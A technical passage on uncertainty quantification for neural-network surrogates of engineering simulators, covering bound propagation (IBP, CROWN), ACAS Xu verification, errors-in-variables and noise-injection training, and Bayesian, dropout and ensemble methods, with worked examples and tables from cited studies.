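CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of how each feature depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

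In the example, the second unit has $l = -3$ and $u = 1$, so its output is at most $(z+3)/4$, where $z = x_1 - x_2 - 1$. The first unit is always on and needs no approximation. Substituting both into the output gives

$$y \;\le\; 2(x_1 + 2x_2) + \tfrac{3}{4}(x_1 - x_2 + 2) \;=\; 2.75\,x_1 + 3.25\,x_2 + 1.5$$

The two opposing effects of $x_2$ are now combined in one coefficient, where they partly cancel. The right-hand side has a maximum of 13.5, when both inputs are 2. This is halfway between IBP's 15 and the true 12. Choosing $\alpha = 0$ gives a lower limit of 0, which is exact.

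In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution from the output back to the input. For an upper bound, it uses each unit's upper line where the coefficient is positive and its lower line where the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. For $x - x$ it returns exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also covers smooth activations such as tanh. Faza and colleagues found that the version they used needs substantially more memory than IBP.

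Finding the exact limits requires splitting the problem into cases. If the second unit is off, $y = 2x_1 + 4x_2$, which is at most 12. If it is on, $y = 5x_1 + x_2 - 3$, which is at most 9 in the box. The maximum is therefore 12. With $n$ undecided ReLUs there can be $2^n$ cases, the difficulty described earlier. Branch-and-bound tools split only the units whose bounding lines are too loose, and discard a case as soon as its bound shows that it cannot change the answer.

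Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools now combine linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six convolutional image classifiers undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Those questions allowed each pixel to change by at most 3% of its range, and the classifiers had been trained to be verifiable. An ordinarily trained surrogate whose input image has a wide tolerance at every point would probably be much harder to verify.

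### Intervals for engineering surrogates

Faza and colleagues tested whether a network can produce output limits directly, without an optimiser. They used three problems: a wavy function of one input with added noise, the Poisson equation in one dimension with an uncertain forcing term at 100 points, and Darcy flow in a notched triangle with uncertain boundary values. The networks for the last two were DeepONets, which take an input field and a location and return the solution there.

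They compared six methods. The simplest is an ordinary network that takes the input limits and predicts the output limits, with no guarantee that they are correct. The others were IBP, CROWN, a network whose weights are themselves intervals, and "midpoint" versions of IBP and CROWN, which are trained to match only the centre of the output interval.

Faza and colleagues trained each method in two settings. In one, the training data were true pairs of input and output intervals. In the other, only single points were available, so they grouped similar points and took the lowest and highest values in each group.

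The table gives results for the largest training set in each case. The percentage, which Faza and colleagues call coverage, is the average share of the true output interval that the predicted interval overlaps. It is not a share of cases, so a predicted interval that spans half the true range scores 50%. The number in brackets is the predicted width relative to the true width.

| Problem and training data | Plain | IBP | CROWN | Interval weights | Midpoint CROWN | Midpoint IBP |
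|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function, intervals | 91% (1.0) | 81% (0.9) | 67% (0.7) | 93% (1.0) | 55% (0.6) | 100% (2.9) |
| Function, points | 55% (0.6) | 34% (0.5) | 41% (0.4) | 52% (0.5) | 52% (0.5) | 100% (3.2) |
| Poisson, intervals | 89% (1.0) | 69% (2.1) | 90% (1.1) | 93% (1.0) | 97% (2.2) | 100% (12.5) |
| Poisson, points | 29% (0.6) | 23% (0.6) | 25% (0.6) | 86% (107) | 86% (1.2) | 80% (5.2) |
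| Darcy, intervals | 80% (1.0) | 93% (1.6) | 94% (1.5) | 72% (1.1) | 98% (1.8) | 97% (1.8) |
| Darcy, points | 82% (1.4) | 77% (1.5) | 85% (1.5) | 37% (1.5) | 93% (1.8) | 95% (1.6) |

On the one-input function with point data, every method except midpoint IBP overlapped between 32% and 55% of the true interval, whatever the size of the training set. Midpoint IBP reached 94% with 10 training intervals and about 99% or more with 25 to 100, but its intervals were three to five times too wide. Its limits were typically off by about 0.2 with 100 training intervals and by 0.3 to 0.5 with fewer, which makes them of little use for a function that only spans 0.6. The trade-off was milder on Darcy flow, where midpoint IBP reached 95% from point data with intervals only 1.6 times too wide.

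The Poisson results from point data are poor because the sampled curves don't represent the whole input box, a problem that will affect other field inputs. A box drawn around a few dozen curves also contains curves that are high everywhere at once. None of the sampled curves looks like that, so the sampled outputs understate the true range and the networks learn intervals that are too narrow. Some training runs for IBP and for interval weights also failed to converge, which Faza and colleagues attribute to the dependency problem. The averages leave out those runs.

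For the one-input function, they also ran an optimiser on an ordinary surrogate. The resulting interval overlapped only 44% to 45% of the true interval with the largest training sets. They explain that the surrogate predicts the average response, while the true intervals include noise. The optimiser took about 217 seconds and the slowest direct method about 0.2 seconds, but that comparison overstates the advantage of the direct methods, because with a single input one could run the network on a fine grid instead. In the two equation problems, they chose cases where the lowest and highest input fields produce the output limits, so two ordinary surrogate runs would have been enough. The speed advantage matters most when there are many inputs with non-monotonic effects, which the study did not test.

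### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

The best-known verification case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks taking up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its heading, and scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

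Reluplex is an exact method that extends a standard algorithm for linear programming and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties over ranges of inputs.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst option | False for 35 networks, which the team later judged acceptable |
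| No "clear of conflict" with the intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, only "clear of conflict" or weak left | False for the one network tested |

The last failure is an input for which the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. Of the other five properties, each checked on one network, Reluplex proved four and timed out on one. The checks in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu questions.

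These proofs cover single decisions, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's advice and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near-collisions to look for normal encounters that could lead to them, and usually found one in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

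They did prove that a version that rounds its inputs to a grid is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). In the original system, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second. Random testing would have been unlikely to find it, since in 150 million simulated encounters of the same type, with a changing altitude difference, no near-collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

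Verification software can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which they state does not guarantee sound results. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer.

### From the network's limits to the simulator's

All these guarantees concern the network. IBP's intervals always contain the network's own range, yet on the one-input function with point data they overlapped only a third of the true one. To say anything about the simulator, one needs a limit $\delta$ on the residual error that holds for every input in the box. If $|s(x) - f(x)| \le \delta$ throughout, and the network's output lies in $[L, U]$, then

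$$L - \delta \;\le\; s(x) \;\le\; U + \delta$$

The largest error in a test set is not such a limit, because the error may be larger between the test points. For a finite table, such as the original ACAS Xu table, one could compare the network with every entry. For a simulator, one also needs to know how fast the error can change. If the error changes by at most $K$ per unit of input, and every point in the box is within a distance $h$ of a test run, then $\delta$ is the largest test error plus $Kh$.

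With one input between 0 and 1, 100 evenly spaced runs, $K = 3$ and a largest test error of 0.01, this gives $\delta = 0.025$. Covering 12 inputs at the same spacing would take $10^{24}$ runs. $K$ depends on the simulator's steepest slope, and engineers can rarely prove how steep that is. A limit on the real quantity would also need a bound on the simulator discrepancy, which no number of simulator runs can provide.

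## Can a network be trained to allow for noisy inputs?

Yes, but training on noisy inputs changes the function that the network learns. The noise may come from measurements in the training data, or an engineer may deliberately add it to clean simulator inputs.

Suppose a sensor's reading is the true input plus independent noise, $x_{\text{obs}} = x + \varepsilon$, which *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) calls the classical measurement error model. An engineer might want the network to learn either the simulator's function $s(x)$, which gives the output at the true input, or $E[s(x)\mid x_{\text{obs}}]$, the average output over all the true inputs that could have produced a given reading.

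A network trained on noisy readings learns the average output for each reading. Many training cases with different true inputs can have nearly the same reading, and the network must return one number for all of them. The mean of their outputs gives the smallest mean squared error.

### How noise flattens the slope

Take $s(x) = \beta x$, with true inputs of mean 0 and variance 4 and measurement noise of variance 1. The readings have variance 5, and their covariance with the output is $4\beta$. The least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance, or $0.8\beta$. In general the slope shrinks by the factor

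$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

The sample size does not appear in this formula, so more data of the same quality won't help. In simulations where one of the network's inputs was noisy, *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that the bias levelled off as the sample grew.

Noisy inputs also shrink the slope that flexible networks learn. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy examples of $y = 2x$. The slope of the predicted outputs against the true outputs was about 0.5 when the noise was as large as the spread of the true inputs, and about 0.9 when the noise was a third as large. Both slopes match the formula, and changing the penalty on large weights made no difference.

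Whether this is a bias, as Ting calls it, depends on what the network is for. If the inputs are Gaussian, a reading of 5 comes from a true input of 4 on average, so $0.8\beta \times 5$ is the best available prediction of the output. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the example as a share of the output's standard deviation.

| Network's slope | Clean inputs | Noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
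| $\beta$ (the simulator's) | 0% | 50% |
| $0.8\beta$ (learned from noisy readings) | 20% | 45% |

The flatter slope gives better predictions for readings like those in the training set, but it is wrong for sensitivity analysis, for clean inputs and for a sensor with a different noise level. It also pulls extreme predictions toward the middle. In Ting's tests on synthetic star spectra with ten wavelength points and 10% noise, the slope was about 0.5. He calculates that a star with a metallicity (a logarithmic measure of its heavy elements) of −2 would be predicted at about −1.5, which could put it in the wrong population of stars.

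### Treating the true inputs as unknowns

Errors-in-variables training aims for the simulator's function even though the training inputs are noisy. It treats the true input of every training example as an unknown and estimates it together with the network's weights. Ting's version minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i - f(\hat x_i))^2}{\sigma_y^2} + \sum_i \frac{(x_{\text{obs},i} - \hat x_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

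where $\hat x_i$ is the estimated true input, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the noise levels of the inputs and outputs. Each $\hat x_i$ starts at the reading and moves if that helps the network fit the output, but the second sum makes it costly to move far.

For a straight line with slope 2 and both noise levels equal to 1, the best estimate gives a weight of 0.2 to the reading and 0.8 to the input implied by the output. With a reading of 3 and an output of 8, which implies an input of 4, the estimate is 3.8. The output gets more weight because dividing by the slope halves its error.

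In the $y = 2x$ tests, this brought the slope of predicted against true outputs back to about 1, even with noise as large as the signal. With three correlated inputs and the same noise, the slope reached only about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network. For the star spectra, it was at least about 0.95 with 10 or 30 wavelength points. Ting tuned the new method to maximise this slope on validation data and the ordinary network to minimise its validation loss, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method. A slope of 1 can also come with a larger error. On noisy readings where noise and signal are equally large, a network that has learned $2x$ exactly has twice the mean squared error of one that has learned the flattened line.

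The method adds one unknown for every input of every training example, so a thousand images of 256 × 256 points would add about 66 million. Ting recommends it for roughly 10 to 100 informative inputs and for noise below half the spread of the true inputs. The method also needs both noise levels, and overestimating $\sigma_x$ can overcorrect the slope.

Martin and Elster (2021) took a Bayesian approach in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*. For each noisy input reading, they drew five plausible true inputs from a Gaussian around it and ran the network on each. They averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the observed output, so the draws that explained the output best counted the most. When they let training choose the input noise, it often shrank to zero, so they fixed its ratio to the output noise. Training took about twice as long.

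They tested the method on two known functions. The first was a curve of one input with a central peak, learned from 300 points, and the second was a wavy function of five inputs, learned from 100,000. The output noise had a standard deviation of 0.30. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval, computed from a noisy reading, contained the function's value at the true input.

| Function | Input noise (standard deviation) | Ordinary network | Errors-in-variables |
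|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.05 | 90% | 97% |
| One input | 0.07 | 82% | 93% |
| One input | 0.10 | 72% | 91% |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 80% | 96% |
| Five inputs | 0.07 | 63% | 92% |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 42% | 79% |

The large improvement probably comes more from how the intervals were computed at prediction time than from training. The ordinary network's intervals covered only the uncertainty in its weights, while the errors-in-variables intervals also included the spread from redrawing the input, which is ordinary propagation. The predictions were no more accurate, and in the five-input case slightly worse. Martin and Elster did not test the ordinary network with input noise propagated through it, which would have been a fairer comparison.

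They also assumed that all true inputs were equally likely in advance. That suits their one-input test, where the true inputs were spread evenly, but elsewhere it can leave most of the shrinkage in place. In the straight-line example, with exact outputs and the correct noise variance, maximising the likelihood under this assumption gives a slope of $0.83\beta$. Replacing the assumption with a Gaussian with the true variance of 4 gives exactly $\beta$.

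*Uncertainty quantification for noisy inputs-outputs in physics-informed neural networks and neural operators* (Zou, Meng and Karniadakis, 2023) compares this kind of inference with a shortcut that converts input noise into extra output noise. The extra noise has variance equal to the squared slope times $\sigma_x^2$. The networks were physics-informed, meaning that their training also penalises violations of a known differential equation. One test used 51 measurements of the equation's source term at slightly wrong positions. The error in the source term was 16.2% when the position noise was ignored, 8.2% when the true positions were inferred, and 9.1% with the shortcut. In a harder test, with an unknown coefficient and only ten measurements of the solution, the error in the solution was 12.5% when the noise was ignored, 2.2% with inference, and 43.9% with the shortcut, which relies on the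 same straight-line approximation as linearisation.

A surrogate trained on clean simulator runs has no shrinkage from input noise to correct, so the true inputs need to be inferred only at prediction time. Zou and colleagues tested this approach on a Fourier neural operator that predicts the final state of a Burgers flow from its initial state. They kept the network fixed and inferred the initial state from eight noisy measurements of it and three of the final state, using the distribution of the training inputs as the prior. The true states mostly lay within the estimated uncertainty. Assuming input noise of 0.001 instead of 0.05 made the estimates of both states worse.

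In their work on bone, Pled and colleagues reduced the noise in the training inputs instead. Their simulated materials were random, so the same material parameters gave different summary quantities in each run. Before training a network to infer the parameters from these quantities, they replaced each run's quantities with a local average over runs with similar parameters. This removes most of the scatter that would flatten the slope. But a real measurement is a single noisy case, so its uncertainty still has to be propagated through the trained network.

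### Adding noise on purpose

Engineers often add fresh random noise to clean training inputs at each step and keep the original targets. For a clean input $x$ with target $y$ and weak noise of variance $\sigma^2$, expanding the network around $x$ gives the average loss

$$E\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,|\nabla f(x)|^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

The last term is small when the network fits its targets, which leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep slopes. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits the proof of this equivalence to Bishop in 1995. In the straight-line example, the average loss for a slope $b$ is $4(b-\beta)^2 + b^2$, smallest at $b = 0.8\beta$. This is the same slope as before, because the training pairs have the same distribution whether the noise comes from a sensor or a random number generator.

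The penalty can therefore make a network less accurate on clean inputs, as the 20% error in the earlier table shows. Curved functions lose their sharp features first. If the simulator's output is a sine wave and the training inputs cover many wavelengths evenly, noise with a standard deviation of a twentieth of the wavelength lowers the learned peaks by 5%, and noise of a tenth of the wavelength lowers them by 18%. This would affect a surrogate for peak stress more than one for average flow.

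But with few training runs, adding noise to the inputs can also improve accuracy on clean inputs. A network can fit every training point and still have spurious ripples between them, which the ordinary loss doesn't penalize. Noisy copies of the points fall where the ripples miss the target, so training removes the ripples. *Quantum machine learning* (2017), a review, cites experiments by An in 1996 in which input noise improved performance on new data in some settings. The noise should be wider than the spurious ripples and much narrower than the real features. To choose the noise level, one can train at several levels and compare errors on held-out clean runs.

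Penalizing the network's slopes directly can be easier to tune than adding noise to the training inputs. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) compares the two methods for a type of network in which only the final layer is trained. Changing the noise level required recomputing the network's features, while changing the strength of the slope penalty only required rescaling a matrix.

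Adding noise to the readings does not undo the flattening caused by measurement noise. Ting says it leaves the flattening unchanged, but in the linear case it flattens the slope further. If the readings have variance 5, adding fresh noise of variance 1 raises the variance to 6, and the slope falls from $0.8\beta$ to $0.67\beta$.

### A second output for the variance

A network can also predict how uncertain its own answer is. It returns a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$ for each input, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood:

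$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log v(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,v(x)}$$

The first term penalises a large variance $v$, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance. The loss is lowest when $v$ equals the average squared error. For example, if the squared errors near some input average 4, the loss is 2.0 with $v = 1$, 1.2 with $v = 4$ and 1.5 with $v = 16$.

A known weakness of the loss is that training can raise the variance where the fit is poor and then do little to improve the mean, because dividing by $v$ reduces the influence of cases with a large predicted variance. *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) counters this by multiplying each case's loss by its predicted standard deviation.

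If a simulator always returns the same answer for the same input and the inputs are clean, the data have no random scatter, so the variance output can learn only the mean's residual error. This is useful if the error is larger in some regions than others. But the network learns it from the training runs, which it fits more closely than new runs. If the mean passes exactly through every training run, the loss keeps falling as $v$ approaches zero. The variance output should therefore be trained, or at least rescaled, on runs that were not used to fit the mean.

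With noisy inputs, the variance also includes the spread of the simulator's output over the true inputs that could have produced a reading. In the straight-line example with Gaussian inputs, this spread adds $0.8\beta^2$ at every reading. Martin and Elster saw both components. Their ordinary network learned an output noise above the true value of 0.30, which they attribute partly to imperfect fit. The learned value fell when input noise accounted for more of the scatter in the model.

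If the sensor's noise varies from case to case, the training data must include that variation. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from a pendulum and compared the variances they learned with the usual error-propagation formula. When the noise varied little in training, the networks learned its average level and returned the same relative uncertainty for every case. With a wider range of noise, their uncertainties came closer to the formula's, but they still overestimated small uncertainties and underestimated large ones.

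### Counting the same noise twice

Suppose the straight-line network learned from noisy readings and has a variance output, which returns $0.8\beta^2$. This variance already includes the sensor's noise. If an engineer takes the sensor's variance of 1 from the data sheet and propagates it through the slope of $0.8\beta$, the calculation adds $0.64\beta^2$. The total of $1.44\beta^2$ makes the interval 34% too wide, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true output about 99% of the time. The noise is also counted twice if the engineer sets the interval's width from errors on noisy held-out cases and then adds propagated noise.

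Even without the extra step, the propagated variance can be the wrong standard for judging a network's uncertainty. Nevin and colleagues trained convolutional networks to add up the pixel values of simulated 32 × 32 galaxy images with noise on every pixel. They compared the learned uncertainty with the standard deviation from the propagation formula, which was 0.1 at the highest noise level. The networks did worst by this measure on the noisy images. But the ensemble's mean squared error on validation images was 0.0047, a typical error of 0.069, so the formula overstated the actual error by about 45%. The formula describes a plain sum of the noisy pixels. A trained network can probably do better by using the simple shapes in galaxy images to average out some of the noise.

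To check for double counting, an engineer can set aside about 200 simulator runs, add realistic sensor noise to their inputs, and run the network on the noisy versions. The squared error divided by the stated variance should average close to 1 over these runs, give or take about 0.1 for 200 cases with Gaussian errors. The table shows what this check would give for the straight-line example, including for a second network trained on clean inputs with a residual error variance of $0.05\beta^2$.

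| Training inputs | Learned variance only | Learned plus propagated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Clean | 21 | 1.0 |

If the average is close to 1 without the propagated variance and well below 1 with it, the learned variance already included the noise. If the average is far above 1 without the propagated variance, the propagation step is necessary.

The check holds only for the noise level used in it. If the engineer installs a better sensor with a noise variance of 0.25, the network trained on noisy inputs still predicts a variance of $0.8\beta^2$, but its actual error variance is $0.32\beta^2$. Its slope is also too flat for the new sensor, so it needs retraining. The network trained on clean inputs needs only the new variance in the propagation step, which is a good reason to keep noise out of the training set when the data come from a simulator.

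## What do Bayesian networks and ensembles add?

Bayesian networks and ensembles add an estimate of model uncertainty, which propagation through a single fixed network leaves out. Both use several networks that fit the training runs, and the spread of their outputs indicates how uncertain the prediction remains given those runs. The spread does not measure error that all the networks share, and in some engineering surrogates this shared error is larger than the error the spread does measure.

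### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights $w$ in place of single values. The calculation starts with a prior $p(w)$, which usually makes weights near zero more likely. It combines the prior with the likelihood $p(D\mid w)$, the probability of the training runs $D$ for a network with weights $w$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

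$$p(w\mid D) \propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$$

The posterior covers networks with very different outputs when there are few simulator runs, and concentrates on networks with nearly the same outputs when there are many. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from the posterior and runs the network with each.

An exact posterior over the 241,164 weights in the surrogate of Zhu and Zabaras is out of reach. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, often an independent Gaussian for every weight. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations of these Gaussians to minimise

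$$E_{q}\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big] + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the misfit to the training runs, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and the prior, which keeps the standard deviations from collapsing to zero.

Treating the weights as independent in the posterior can make the uncertainty much too small. Suppose the network is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. Every training run has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and together the runs determine $w_1 + w_2$ with a variance of 0.01. They contain no information about $w_1 - w_2$, so at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, where there are no training data, the output's posterior standard deviation is 1.41. The best independent Gaussians give 0.14, which is ten times too small. Both weights need narrow distributions to keep the variance of their sum small, and this also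 narrows the distribution of their difference.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior without assuming a simple shape. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling across a landscape whose valleys are the most probable networks, and records positions along the way. Fotias and Gaganis (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage*, compared it with variational inference, dropout, ensembles and other surrogates for choosing carbon dioxide injection schedules, in one case with about 1,000 decision variables. The more exact methods could take far longer to train without consistently finding better schedules. This is weak evidence about the quality of the intervals, because optimisation mainly requires choosing which schedules to simulate next.

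Zhu and Zabaras used Stein variational gradient descent, which represents the posterior by a small set of complete networks that train together. At each step, network $i$ moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}\log p(w_j\mid D) + \nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the number of networks and $k$ is a similarity measure that falls from 1 towards 0 as two sets of weights move apart. The first part moves the networks towards weights that fit the training runs and agree with the prior. The second pushes each network away from its neighbours so that they do not all reach the same solution. With a single network, the second part is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

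Zhu and Zabaras trained 20 networks in this way, each from a different random start, in about 2,000 to 7,000 seconds on one graphics processor. For a given input, their predicted variance is the variance of the 20 outputs plus a noise variance that the method learns from the training runs. Their simulator is deterministic, so this noise term represents residual error.

### Dropout as a source of networks

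Dropout switches off each unit with probability $p$ at every training step, which discourages units from relying too much on each other. Gal and Ghahramani reinterpreted it in 2016 as approximate Bayesian inference (Chavare, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*). MC dropout keeps switching units off at random after training. One runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate. Only one network has to be trained and stored.

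The size of this spread follows from a short calculation. Suppose dropout acts on the last hidden layer, where unit $i$ has activation $h_i(x)$ and output weight $w_i$. The network scales up the surviving units by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average output unchanged. The variance over random masks is then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \big(w_i\,h_i(x)\big)^2$$

If 100 units contribute 0.1 each to an output of 10, a dropout rate of 0.05 gives a standard deviation of 0.23, and a rate of 0.15 gives 0.42. The training data affect this standard deviation only through the weights and activations.

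Someone has to choose the rate, and Chavare calls sensitivity to this choice the most common criticism of the method. Concrete dropout replaces the on-off switch with a smooth random number between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust $p$ for each layer along with the weights. Training then minimises the data loss plus

$$\lambda \sum_l \big[p_l\log p_l + (1-p_l)\log(1-p_l)\big]$$

where $p_l$ is the rate in layer $l$. This extra term is lowest at $p_l = 0.5$, so it keeps the rates from collapsing to zero. It removes the manual choice of $p$ but introduces a choice of $\lambda$. Chavare set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and started all rates at 0.10, while Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, used 0.0001 and 0.05.

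The two studies also interpret the learned rates differently. In Chavare's network, the rates rose to 0.12–0.14 in the layers that merge information about the part's geometry and fell to 0.08–0.09 in most others. He concludes that the geometry layers carry the greatest uncertainty. Tangsali and colleagues state that learned rates do not directly measure how much uncertainty a layer contributes. Their interpretation is safer, because a rate depends on both $\lambda$ and how much masking the layer can tolerate.

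### A Gaussian process on the last layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on how close the inputs are. Its variance is small near training points and rises with distance from them. Exact training time grows with the cube of the number of training points. When inputs are high-dimensional, most points are far from one another.

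Tangsali and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a neural network converts each input into a short list of features and a Gaussian process replaces the network's final layer. The covariance between two points depends on the distance $r$ between their features, in units of a learned length scale:

$$k(r) = \sigma_f^2\Big(1+\sqrt5\,r+\tfrac{5}{3}r^2\Big)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}$$

With one exactly known training point, the variance is 31% of its maximum $\sigma_f^2$ half a length scale away from that point, 73% at one length scale and 98% at two. A large training set would make the calculation too slow, so the method summarises it with a smaller set of learned reference points. One run of the network gives both the prediction and its variance.

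If the network maps an unfamiliar input to features like those of a training case, the distance between the two sets of features is small and the Gaussian process predicts a small variance. Tangsali and colleagues therefore warn that the variance will not necessarily grow for every kind of unfamiliar input.

They also train a small extra network to predict a variance for the residual error, and add it to the Gaussian process's own.

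Pointwise variances do not give the uncertainty of a total, such as the drag on a car, because they leave out the covariances between points. Dropout and ensembles produce multiple complete fields, so one can calculate the drag from each field and use the spread of the results to estimate its uncertainty.

### Training several networks

A deep ensemble is several networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights and usually with the training data in a different order. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. The method has no explicit prior, and nothing guarantees that the networks are a fair sample of the posterior. It works to the extent that the networks disagree where the training data don't determine the function.

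Averaging improves accuracy for a reason that also shows what the spread leaves out. If $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the networks' outputs for some input, $\bar f$ is their average and $s$ is the simulator's answer, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-s)^2 = (\bar f-s)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The last term is their variance, and averaging their predictions reduces the squared error by exactly that amount. The remaining term, $(\bar f-s)^2$, is the squared error of the ensemble's prediction, which the variance does not include. The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it also applies to Stein networks and dropout samples.

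### Uncertain inputs and uncertain networks together

When the inputs are uncertain too, one draws $N$ inputs from their distribution and runs all of them through each of the $S$ networks, which gives a table of outputs with $S$ rows and $N$ columns. Zhu and Zabaras's 20 networks and 10,000 inputs require 200,000 network runs, which take a little over three minutes at a millisecond each. Using the same inputs for every network keeps differences between input samples from being mistaken for disagreement between the networks.

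The law of total variance, derived earlier, can split the variance of this table in either of two orders. Zhu and Zabaras find the mean and variance of each row, over all inputs for one network. Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, find the mean and variance of each column, over all networks for one input. Both orders give the same total variance, but they divide it into components that measure different things.

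In the earlier invented example, the networks $f = X$ and $f = 3X$ are equally plausible, and $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the total variance is 5.

| Quantity | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance over inputs, one network at a time | 5 | Expected variance left if the right network were known |
| Average variance over networks, one input at a time | 1 | Expected variance left if the true input were known |
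| Variance of the network-averaged output | 4 | Effect of the input alone |
| Variance of the input-averaged output | 0 | Effect of the network alone |

The input alone and the network alone account for 4 of the total variance of 5. The remaining 1 is an interaction that arises because the networks disagree about how strongly the output responds to the input. It exists only while both the input and the right network are unknown, so it belongs to neither alone. An engineer choosing between a better sensor and more simulator runs should compare the first two rows. Learning the input would cut the variance from 5 to 1 on average. Learning the right network would leave it at 5 on average, but the actual value could be 1 or 9.

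With few networks, the estimated input part is slightly too large, because averaging over the networks doesn't remove all of their disagreement. The excess is the interaction divided by the number of networks $S$, so with 20 networks it is a twentieth of the interaction. A more serious limit is that 20 networks give the standard deviation across networks only to within about 16%, by the earlier formula for sampling error, and sampling more inputs doesn't reduce this error.

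If only the total variance is needed, 10,000 runs are enough instead of 200,000. One can pick a network at random for each input, or a fresh mask with dropout, and take the variance of the outputs. The full table is useful for splitting the variance and for showing how much the output's distribution differs between networks. In the example, the probability that the output exceeds 3 is 0.13% for one network and 15.9% for the other. Their average of 8% is the right overall probability, but a designer would want to know that the two networks differ this much.

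The methods also need different amounts of computing:

| Method | Networks to train | Network runs for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference, 20 draws | 1 | 200,000 |
| Stein method, 20 networks | 20 | 200,000 |
| MC dropout, 20 masks | 1 | 200,000 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 networks | 10 | 100,000 |
| Gaussian-process layer | 1 | 10,000 |

The Gaussian-process layer returns a variance directly, so it needs only one run per input. These separate variances are enough for the column-by-column split. The uncertainty in the output's overall mean also depends on how errors at different inputs vary together, which takes further calculation.

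All of this assumes that the input distribution does not depend on the networks, which is true when the inputs come from a data sheet or a known random field. The assumption fails when an engineer uses the surrogate to infer the inputs from measured outputs, because each network then implies a different set of plausible inputs. Roberts and colleagues review several ways to combine the two uncertainties in that case. They also point out that the plausible inputs often occupy a small region that the simulator runs may have missed.

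### Flow through rock

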